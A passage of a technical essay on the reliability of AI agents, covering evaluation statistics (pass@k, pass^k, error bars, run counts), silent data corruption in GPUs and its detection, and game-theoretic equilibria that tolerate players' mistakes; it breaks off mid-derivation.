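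*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that "one run is one draw". Fixing the seed doesn't change this, because it only repeats the same draw. Another seed might have produced a failure instead of a success.

Removing randomness can also make an agent worse. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, an open-weight coding model, on the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 31.4% of them at temperature 1 but only 20.4% with greedy decoding (temperature 0). Devstral-2, a larger model, did about equally well at temperatures 0.2 and 0. The DeepSWE result is evidence against greedy decoding more than against determinism, since an operator can also get exact repetition by sampling with a fixed seed.

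### Pass@k and pass^k

The usual score for an agent is pass@1, its average success rate on a single attempt. Suppose two agents both score 50%. One solves half the tasks every time and never solves the rest, while the other solves every task half the time. Two further measures tell them apart: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability ρ, independently on each attempt, then for that task

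pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

pass^k = ρ^k

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves half the tasks always, the rest never | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |

Which agent is better depends on the job. If a program can check each answer, the second agent can keep trying and will soon solve almost every task. But an agent that issues refunds gets one attempt per customer. The first agent is easier to manage for that job, because its operator can find out which tasks it fails and give them to a person. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this point about agents that fail on a fixed set of tasks. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that even coding agents usually get one attempt, since engineers don't run an agent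 fifty times and pick the best result.

Real agents fall between the two extremes. In another of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had always solved the same tasks, all three figures would have been 34.4%. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on every attempt, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%.

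An evaluator doesn't know ρ and has to estimate these measures from n runs per task, of which c succeed. The standard estimators are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With seven successes in ten runs and k = 3, 35 of the 120 groups qualify, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29.2%.

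Putting the observed success rate into ρ^k gives 0.7³, or 34.3%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this estimate is too high on average because it amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so one successful run can count two or three times in the same group. They credit the pass@k estimator to Chen and colleagues (2021) and the pass^k estimator to Yao and colleagues (2024), who introduced it with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

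Both formulas require n to count complete, independent attempts. Jiang and colleagues warn against counting the unit tests within one attempt instead. An agent that passes four of ten tests in a single submission would then get a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes two of five would get 100%, though neither has solved its task. Their estimates of the resulting inflation come from synthetic data, so they don't establish how common the mistake is. In a small trial on five real SWE-bench tasks, the agent passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but resolved only one task.

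### Which tasks, and which runs

A benchmark score can mislead because the agent was lucky in its runs, or because the evaluator happened to choose tasks that suit it. How much the choice of tasks matters depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's announcement, *New Report*.

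For generalized accuracy, suppose the evaluator draws M tasks at random and runs the agent N times on each. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average score as

τ² / M + q / (MN)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success probability across tasks, and q is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), the variance of a single run's outcome. The standard error is the square root of the expression. Repeating runs increases N, which shrinks only the second term, but adding tasks shrinks both terms.

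The two agents with a pass@1 of 50% are the extreme cases. The agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has a τ² of 0.25 and a q of zero, while the agent that solves each task half the time has a τ² of zero and a q of 0.25. On 100 tasks with one run each, both scores have a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 25 runs per task, the error falls to 1 point for the inconsistent agent but stays at 5 for the consistent one. An evaluator can't tell the two agents apart from one run per task, because τ² and q always add up to the same total for a given average score.

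Treating every run as a new task makes the error bar too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of widely varying difficulty, with 20 runs each, and the average score was 48.25%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5. Unlimited runs per task would have lowered the correct standard error only to about 7.1, because there were still only 20 tasks.

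The two-term formula itself is not new. Milletarì and Kundu cite Miller's 2024 paper on error bars for language-model evaluations, and the underlying rule is standard statistics. Their framework applies the rule again at higher levels, such as from tasks to types of business, and combines it with exact variances for pass@k and pass^k. For a single task, the variance of the pass^k estimate is

Σᵣ [ C(k, r) · C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k) ] · (ρ^(2k−r) − ρ^(2k)), for r from 1 to k

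The part in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k runs have exactly r runs in common. The more the groups overlap, the less independent information they contain. For a task that an agent solves 90% of the time, pass^5 is 59%. By this formula, an estimate of pass^5 has a standard error of about 49 points from five runs and 23 points from 20 runs, while the plain success rate from 20 runs has a standard error of under 7 points. A pass^k estimate for a single task therefore needs far more runs than pass@1 and is nearly worthless without them. Averaging over 100 such tasks, with 20 runs each, would reduce the standard error to about 2.3 points.

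The framework assumes that runs of a given task are independent and that tasks are random draws from the population of interest. Both assumptions can fail. Runs on the same defective chip, for example, are not independent, and benchmark designers often choose tasks deliberately. More runs can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

Keller and colleagues separate the two layers another way, with a statistical model that estimates a difficulty for each question. It often gives narrower error bars but requires more assumptions. They applied it to 22 language models and found a mild version of the two-agent example. The models averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about logical validity. However, they answered each table problem more consistently than each logic question, and their performance varied more across the table problems.

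### Choosing the number of runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two agents does better on a fixed benchmark. The number of runs of the whole benchmark needed for each agent is roughly

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

where δ is the difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score from run to run. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference between equal agents, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. Halving δ quadruples the number of runs.

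Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation in their coding experiments (1.5 points), detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. A 1-point improvement takes 8 runs at the smallest deviation they observed (0.7 points) and 51 at the largest (1.8 points). A single run can be enough to detect a 10-point difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that these deviations are not universal constants, so evaluators should first measure the spread on their own tasks.

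These numbers account for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is an extreme case, with 52 runs per pairing on a single task. This design shows in detail how the results vary on that task but not how they would vary on others.

With a fixed budget of B runs and N runs per task, the variance of an estimate of average success on new tasks is (Nτ² + q) / B. This is smallest when N is 1, so an evaluator who wants only that average should run as many different tasks as possible, once each. But one run per task can't measure consistency, and estimating pass^5 takes at least five runs per task. Many benchmarks also have only a few hundred tasks, and once the evaluator has used them all, any remaining runs must be repeats.

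Testing two agents on the same tasks makes the difference between them easier to measure, because much of the variation in task difficulty cancels out. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model from the Qwen family before and after further training, on about 500 business tasks. On the 104 banking tasks, its success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. These two rates have standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points, but the reported standard error of the gain is only 1.2 points. With 20 runs per task, random variation between runs would produce an error of about that size on its own. The reported error therefore seems to apply only to these 104 tasks, and the gain on other banking requests is less certain.

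The same comparison shows why it is useful to report more than one measure. Across all the tasks, pass@1 rose clearly, but the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and at 20 attempts the two versions were almost equal. Pass^k also improved. The training had mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve sometimes, and had enabled it to solve few new ones.

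### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance now recommends repeated runs but leaves the number to the evaluator. The most recent example is *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. It advises evaluators to run several trials per test item, document how many, and report results with a measure of uncertainty. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the document in July and describes it as the network's first.

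The guidance formally excludes evaluations of agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including an example protocol from the evaluator METR.

In January 2026 NIST published draft voluntary guidelines that cover both language models and agents, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Princeton comment says the draft correctly identifies both sources of variation but treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement because evaluators cannot measure consistency without them.

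### Four dimensions of reliability

The comment draws on research by Rabanser and colleagues, who divide an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They derived these four categories from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial control, and defined twelve metrics to measure them. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

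| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs match across runs | Outcomes vary in all models; agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope with failures and new formats; rewording still hurts many |
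| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Average confidence has become more accurate; on GAIA, agents are no better at telling which tasks they failed |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how harmful the violations are | The newest models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

"Predictability" here means only how well the agent's own confidence predicts its success. An outsider might still predict the agent's success accurately from past results, even if the agent judges its own chances badly.

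Overall reliability, which combines the first three dimensions, improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

The study measures outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 1. An agent that solves every task half the time should score 0, but with only five runs per task it would average 0.2, because chance alone makes some tasks look consistent. The low scores in the study are, if anything, slightly too high. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety.

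One objection is that reliability will improve without separate work as models get better, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at perfect accuracy but point out that current agents are far from it. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The researchers also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use.

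### What a probability leaves open

A probability doesn't explain a particular act or let anyone reproduce it. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the customer can know that this happens in one run out of 2,000 and still not know why it happened this time. Without an exact replay, an investigator would have to compare many runs, and at that rate would need about 20,000 to see ten deletions.

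Rates are also hard to establish for failures that testing never produces. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3 / n

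300 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 100,000, the limit for the SIL 4 safety grade, would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, so evaluators extrapolate to estimate the rates of very rare harms. The usual standard error calculation is misleading here because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, it gives an error of zero when no run fails, although the true rate may not be zero.

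The 3/n bound also depends on how the evaluator spreads the runs over tasks. Suppose an agent always fails on one task in 100 and never on the others. An evaluator who tries 300 randomly chosen tasks once each has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Ten runs on each of 30 randomly chosen tasks also make 300 runs, but the chance is only 26%.

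## The case for guarding against hardware faults

Failures can cluster on particular machines as well as on particular tasks. In a 2025 account of hardware faults in its data centres, Meta puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. If one GPU in a thousand computes wrongly, an evaluator who tests an agent on a server with eight GPUs has only a 0.8% chance of using a defective one, while a service that runs the agent on 10,000 GPUs would have about ten. The evaluator's results would therefore probably come from healthy GPUs, and repeating the tests on the same server would not show how the agent behaves on the defective ones.

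A chip that computes wrongly usually stays in service because the error triggers no alert, and it can keep corrupting the work of every agent that runs on it. Someone has to check the hardware, because better testing of the agent doesn't solve this problem.

### How chips come to make mistakes

A particle from space can flip a bit in a working chip. Airbus suspected this after a JetBlue A320 in cruise pitched down for four or five seconds on October 30, 2025, before the autopilot corrected it. Twenty-two people had minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French air-accident investigators (BEA), reports that the drop in pitch probably happened during a switchover between flight-control computers. Four weeks after the incident, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the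 flight controls. Airlines had to change the software on roughly 6,000 aircraft, in most cases by going back to an earlier version (Tom's Hardware, *Data corruption hobbles Airbus fleet, firm orders immediate software fix*).

Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist quoted by Asianet Newsable, suspects a cosmic ray rather than the sun, noting that solar radiation was normal that day. The US investigation was still open when Dewi Daniels wrote about the incident for the Safety-Critical Systems Club. Daniels reports that Airbus traced the weakness to a recent software release, which explains why reverting to an older version was a remedy. Engineers can write software that tolerates a flipped bit, even though they can't keep cosmic rays away from an aircraft.

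More atmosphere shields chips on the ground, and particle strikes cause few of their errors. Meta puts the historical rate of bit flips from such strikes at about one fault per million devices, a thousandth of its rate for silent data corruption. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also call these flips comparatively rare on Earth, but add that they may matter more if companies build data centres in space.

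Most silent errors in data centres come from defective chips. Some chips leave the factory with a defect that the manufacturer's tests missed, and others wear out. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked when defective GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, first made errors. A quarter failed in tests before entering service, another quarter within two months, another 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU started making errors, they usually became more frequent. According to the vendor, heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

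A circuit can also be slightly too slow. Each result has to arrive before the next tick of the processor's clock. If one path through the circuit has almost no time to spare, a small drop in voltage can make its result arrive late, and the chip then uses a wrong value. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that identified such marginal timing as the major source of silent errors in CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers.

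Finally, an attacker can flip bits on purpose. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, induced eight bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA workstation GPU whose error correction was off. They showed that a single flip in an image-recognition model's weights could reduce its accuracy by 56% to 80%.

### What error-correcting memory misses

Standard error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two. Altenbernd and colleagues note that it can miss three or more flips and does nothing about errors on unprotected connections or in arithmetic.

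Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones running the same work. The number of memory errors the hardware reported was unrelated to the wrong results, and clock speeds and temperatures looked normal. They conclude that memory was not the source of the silent errors they studied. Another team at ByteDance found an exception, described in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A single bit changed in a stored number, and the memory should have repaired it, but the change did not trigger the memory's protection.

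The wrong values rarely look suspicious. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and examined 600 million corrupted values. Only 1% were infinities or NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result), the values software most often checks for. About half had become zero, and nearly all the rest were ordinary numbers.

Error correction is more useful against deliberate flips, but it doesn't stop all of them. After GPUHammer, NVIDIA urged customers to enable it (The Hacker News, 2025), and doing so stopped the original attack. In August 2026 the same research group published GPUThor, a stronger attack that works on four workstation GPUs with error correction enabled. *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the researchers recorded 387 double-bit errors, which the hardware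 detected but couldn't repair, and two triple-bit errors, which it corrected to the wrong value without warning.

The researchers found no flips in HBM, the kind of memory in most data-centre GPUs. According to a security notice from the research-computing network OSG (2026), NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but only together with other measures. These include isolating the host computer's memory from the GPU, monitoring error counts, and reviewing which users share a GPU.

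### Counting faults

Published fault counts are easy to misread because they use different denominators. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two older figures from large training runs at Meta and Google. The newer figures come from the two ByteDance teams, who presented their papers at the same conference in July 2026.

| Where | Count | Denominator |
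|---|---|---|
| Meta's data centres (2025) | About 1 fault | 1,000 devices, over an unstated period |
| Meta's Llama 3 training run (2024) | 6 interruptions | One job on about 16,000 GPUs for 54 days |
| Google's Gemini training (2023) | 1 event every week or two | One training effort, number of chips not stated |
| ByteDance, Lei and colleagues (2026) | 18 incidents on 13 GPUs | 35 million GPU-hours |
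| ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues (2026) | 40 | Number of GPUs in the fleet not stated |

Zheng and colleagues describe the 40 cases as "incidents" in one place and as defective GPUs in another. Neither reading gives a rate without the size of the fleet.

The ByteDance figures from Lei and colleagues give a rate of about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs, which uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day, would have an incident about every eight days. Meta's Llama 3 run used roughly 21 million GPU-hours, or about 3.5 million per interruption. But Meta counted only errors that interrupted the job, while 15 of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused no visible failure. Counting only the three visible ones, ByteDance had one per 12 million GPU-hours. Its hardware and screening may have differed from Meta's, so the lower rate doesn't show that GPUs have become more reliable.

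All 18 incidents came from lasting faults that recurred on the same GPUs. Thirteen occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, after engineers had removed the faulty GPUs they had found by then. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later.

For a single agent, the average risk is tiny. If serving an agent were as demanding as training, a server with eight GPUs would have about one chance in 240,000 of an incident in any given hour. But this average combines a few machines where errors recur with many where they almost never happen. Meta warns that one faulty machine in a service can affect thousands of users, and that its corrupted output may get past rules meant to protect privacy. An error does not necessarily change an agent's action, and researchers study whether it does by injecting faults into running agents.

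### Why tests miss defective GPUs

The most direct defence is to test every machine regularly. Meta's Fleetscanner runs tests during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, so a GPU that develops a fault just after a test could stay in service for almost two months. A second tool, Ripple, runs alongside ordinary work, using tests that last from milliseconds to seconds, and covers the fleet in days.

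Offline tests for defective GPUs run standard calculations, which many of those GPUs do correctly. Zheng and colleagues tried three offline tools on GPUs that ByteDance had confirmed were defective, and the tools found 37.5%, 30% and 20% of them. Some GPUs made errors only in one number format, or only when the inputs fell within a certain range. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single matrix unit, which got multiplications wrong that the ordinary arithmetic circuits beside it got right.

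Even a calculation that can expose a fault may not do so on the first attempt. On one GPU with a known defect, Lei and colleagues trained the same small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run differed from the rest. Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had originally exposed each defective GPU, and the failure rates ranged from every replay to one in 100 million. When the rates vary this much, no test of a fixed length can guarantee that a GPU is healthy.

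Screening also changes which faults remain. In Lei and colleagues' sample of eight faulty machines, the vendor's diagnostic tests found only two, although earlier work had reported that such tests catch about 70%. The eight had already passed strict tests before entering service, so the easily detected defects were gone. An operator who keeps using the same test will therefore catch a shrinking share of the remaining faults.

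Meta's third tool looks for machines whose programs crash in unusual ways, without running any tests. Meta reports that it outperforms test-based methods by 41%. But the same method found only 17.5% of ByteDance's defective GPUs, because the logs looked abnormal only after the damage was done. Crashes are also easy to misread. In one ByteDance case, a GPU miscounted the tokens assigned to part of a model, and the program stopped later with an error message that pointed to correct code.

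### Checking the work itself

If a GPU fails only on certain real work, the surest way to catch the fault is to check the output of that work. Running everything twice on different machines would detect nearly all such errors but would double the computation. Meta describes a less compute-intensive version for training, in which "shadow" machines repeat randomly chosen steps and the job stops if the results differ.

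AEGIS, the system that Lei and colleagues built, checks matrix multiplications with a checksum instead of repeating them. For matrices A and B, and a column of ones written **1**,

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side adds up each row of AB. The right side adds up the rows of B first and then multiplies A by those sums, which takes far less work than computing AB again. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty circuit had produced 54 instead of 50, the second row of the product would add up to 97 rather than 93, which would reveal the error.

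With real models, rounding also makes the two sides differ slightly, and in bfloat16 this noise can hide a fault. AEGIS therefore adds up the product while it is still in the GPU's 32-bit accumulators, before the final rounding. In Lei and colleagues' tests, checksums computed from the rounded values detected errors comparably well only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large. When a difference looks suspicious, AEGIS saves the relevant inputs, repeats that part of the calculation during an idle moment, and reports a fault only if the bits of the two results differ.

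AEGIS also checks work that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. The two versions should be bitwise identical on healthy hardware, so AEGIS stores a short fingerprint of each and compares them. This method caught 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings caught the other six. ByteDance ran the checksums on only a sample of the work to keep the slowdown to 0.86%. Other checks found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed, and Lei and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more.

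A service that only runs trained models doesn't normally recompute its intermediate results in this way. It could use checksums, but most of the repeated computation would be extra work.

### Replaying work to find the faulty chip

When a defective GPU disrupts training, engineers have to find it among thousands. In one case, ByteDance engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. The first two showed a sudden jump in the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The next two ran normally. Four of the remaining six also showed a jump, but at different steps. A software bug would normally have appeared at the same step each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

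SDCHunter, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, finds faulty GPUs by comparison rather than guesswork. It divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same model and data, and compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between groups of GPUs. If the fingerprints differ, a third set of machines can repeat the work to show which half is wrong. Within an hour, the job resumes without the suspect machines. Engineers then replay the faulty step in more detail and trace the first number that differs to the faulty GPU.

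SDCHunter found all the defective GPUs that ByteDance had confirmed, but that count leaves out any defective GPU that no method has caught. When Zheng and colleagues inserted artificial errors, SDCHunter found 91% of them.

SDCHunter compares results bit for bit, which works only if healthy machines produce identical results. In ordinary training they often don't, because a change in the network or in the number of GPUs can change the rounding. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training on 64 and 128 healthy GPUs, and the loss differed by more than it did when they introduced a faulty GPU, so comparing those runs could not have distinguished the fault from rounding.

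Exact repetition is therefore useful for guarding against hardware faults even if nobody needs an agent to repeat its actions. ByteDance's deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. Deterministic inference has usually added far more overhead, probably because a server's batches keep changing size while the steps of a training job stay much the same.

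An operator that runs deterministic inference could check a service in the same way, by replaying a sample of requests on a second machine. Suppose the operator replays 1% of requests, and a defective GPU corrupts one reply in 1,000. A mismatch would turn up about once in every 100,000 requests that the GPU handles. This would find a busy faulty machine fairly soon, but it would not protect users who had already received corrupted replies.

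A mismatch doesn't always mean a chip is faulty. AEGIS once raised an alarm because a bug in the training software had written data to the wrong place in memory.

### Training a different model from the one intended

Errors during training can end up in the finished model and affect every copy of it. Ma and colleagues studied this with 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained identical models on each faulty server and a healthy one, using a compiler that fixed the order of operations, so any difference had to come from the fault.

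On the worst of the faulty servers, nearly 3% of the numbers produced by the attention calculation were wrong on average, while three servers made no errors in that experiment. Within a single training step, the errors changed the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, by at most about 5% of its size. Over many steps, the loss stayed close to that of the healthy run, but the weights drifted away from the healthy run's weights. When Ma and colleagues gave models further training on the faulty servers, most performed about as well as those trained on the healthy one. On some servers, though, the loss jumped, and in some cases this ruined the weights completely.

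Experiments with artificial faults also show that the loss is an unreliable way to detect errors. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of a small model. Most flips hardly affected the final loss, but every run with faults ended with different weights. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that the errors that disturbed the loss most at the time were not the ones with the most lasting effect. Errors in the values that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to caused only a small disturbance at first but left the largest difference at the end. Both teams inserted errors far more often than real hardware produces them, so their results show that these effects are possible but not how common they are.

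A hardware fault that changes a model's weights during training doesn't necessarily make the model worse, since training with another seed would also change them. An evaluator who tests the finished model tests it with those changes included, so the resulting predictions still apply. The changes are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on the training record instead, such as an auditor who repeats the training from the same data and seed and expects to get the same model.

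## The case for choosing strategies that allow for mistakes

Exact repetition, repeated testing and hardware checks don't eliminate all errors. An agent that deals with other agents will therefore sometimes face an action that nobody intended, and its designer has to allow for that. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides a rule for doing so, which is to choose a strategy that remains the best one even if the other players may make mistakes.

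### Nash equilibrium and the trembling hand

A strategy specifies what a player does at every point where it might have to move, either by naming one action or by giving a probability for each. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ. Here uᵢ is the player's expected payoff and s₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, so the condition means that nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, explains the appeal of this condition. If a theory of rational play recommended anything else, some player who knew the theory would have a reason to disobey it.

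The definition assumes that everyone else follows their strategy exactly. In the game below, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Down | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Up-Left and Down-Right are both Nash equilibria, because neither player can gain by switching alone. A player who did so would drop from 1 to 0 from Up-Left and still get 2 from Down-Right. Both players prefer Down-Right.

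Now suppose that the column player means to choose Right but errs to Left with probability e. The row player's two actions then earn

Up: 2(1 − e) + 1e = 2 − e

Down: 2(1 − e) + 0e = 2 − 2e

Up is better for any e above zero. The same calculation applies to the column player if the row player might err, so both players abandon the better outcome and end up with the worse one.

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, built a general test out of such errors. As van Damme describes it, a player who has to move suffers "momentary insanity" with a small probability ε, and then takes each available action with some positive probability. If the strategy prescribes action c with probability s(c), and the player would take it during a lapse with probability σ(c), its actual probability is

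(1 − ε) · s(c) + ε · σ(c)

Every action therefore has some probability of being played by mistake. The players know this and choose their best strategies with these lapses in mind, which gives an equilibrium of the disturbed game. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of such equilibria as the probability of a lapse shrinks to zero. In the game above, only Up-Left qualifies.

Selten was mainly concerned with games of several moves, where a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose a company is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters, the incumbent can give way, in which case the company gets 3 and the incumbent gets 1, or fight, in which case both get nothing. "Stay out" and "fight any entrant" form a Nash equilibrium, because the incumbent never has to fight. But if the company might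 enter by accident, planning to fight lowers the incumbent's average payoff, and the equilibrium fails the test. Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one perfect equilibrium.

AI researchers use the test too. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends it to multi-agent influence diagrams, which show how agents' decisions, chance events and payoffs depend on one another.

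### Error rates that do not vanish

Down-Right failed only because a player could switch away from it without losing anything. If it gave each player 2.1 instead of 2, Down would yield 2.1(1 − e) and Up would yield 2 − e, so Down would be the better choice as long as e was below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

With the higher payoff, Down-Right is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other's. A player who switches loses 0.1, and a small enough chance of error can't offset that loss. A strict equilibrium therefore survives every kind of tremble, provided trembles are rare enough. Perfection is a weaker guarantee because, as Van Damme points out, an equilibrium counts as perfect if some pattern of vanishing trembles supports it, even if others would overturn it.

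An AI agent's errors don't shrink to zero as Selten's do, so in practice they have to be rare enough. If Down-Right has a payoff of 2 + d, it remains the better choice as long as the error rate e is below d / (1 + d). That limit is just under 1% for a bonus d of 0.01 and 50% for a bonus of 1. In the earlier example of an agent with a 0.1% chance of a departure at each step, 9.5% of 100-step runs contain at least one. If every departure led to the wrong final action, that rate would exceed the limit for a bonus of 0.1, which is about 9.1%.

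A tiny incentive can then make both players lose a large benefit. At an error rate of 10%, Up earns 1.90 and Down earns 1.89, so the row player switches, and then the column player does better by switching too. Counting both players' errors, each then averages about 1.01, instead of the 1.89 they would have averaged by staying with Down-Right. The designer of an agent therefore needs to compare the other agents' measured error rate with the margin that keeps the agreement stable, and a proof that the equilibrium is perfect doesn't provide either number.

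### When costly mistakes are rarer

Selten's test places no limit on how likely a disastrous mistake is compared with a harmless one. A poor equilibrium can therefore pass because the players are guarding against a mistake that hardly anyone would make. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, a set of course slides, gives this example:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
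| Middle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| Bottom | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Top-Left, Middle-Centre and Bottom-Right are all Nash equilibria. Bottom-Right fails Selten's test because Bottom is never better than Middle and is worse if the column player errs, but Middle-Centre passes. Suppose the column player means to choose Centre but errs to Left with probability p and to Right with probability q. Top then earns p − 9q and Middle earns −7q, so Middle is better whenever q is more than half of p. But erring to Right lowers the column player's payoff by about 7, while erring to Left barely affects it, so it is strange to expect errors to Right that often.

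Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) rules this out by assuming that players take more care to avoid more harmful mistakes. If action a is worse for a player than action b, the probability of a can be at most ε times that of b. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such behaviour as ε shrinks to zero. In the example, q becomes negligible compared with p, so Top does better than Middle and only Top-Left remains an equilibrium.

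Middle-Centre would also have failed Selten's test without Bottom and Right in the game. Van Damme lists this sensitivity to actions that nobody should take among the flaws Myerson wanted to remove.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, made the probability of every action depend on its payoff. In the common "logit" version, a player takes action a with probability

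P(a) = exp(λ · π(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ · π(b))

where π(a) is the action's expected payoff and λ measures the player's precision. At λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and as λ grows the player almost always takes the best action. The payoffs themselves depend on how often the other players err. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies the formula for everyone at once. Unlike Selten's trembles, the noise stays in the model, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, emphasize.

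This changes the result for the first game, even when Down-Right pays 2.1. Let p be the probability that the row player chooses Up, which by symmetry is also the probability that the column player chooses Left. Up then earns 1.1p − 0.1 more than Down, so an equilibrium must satisfy

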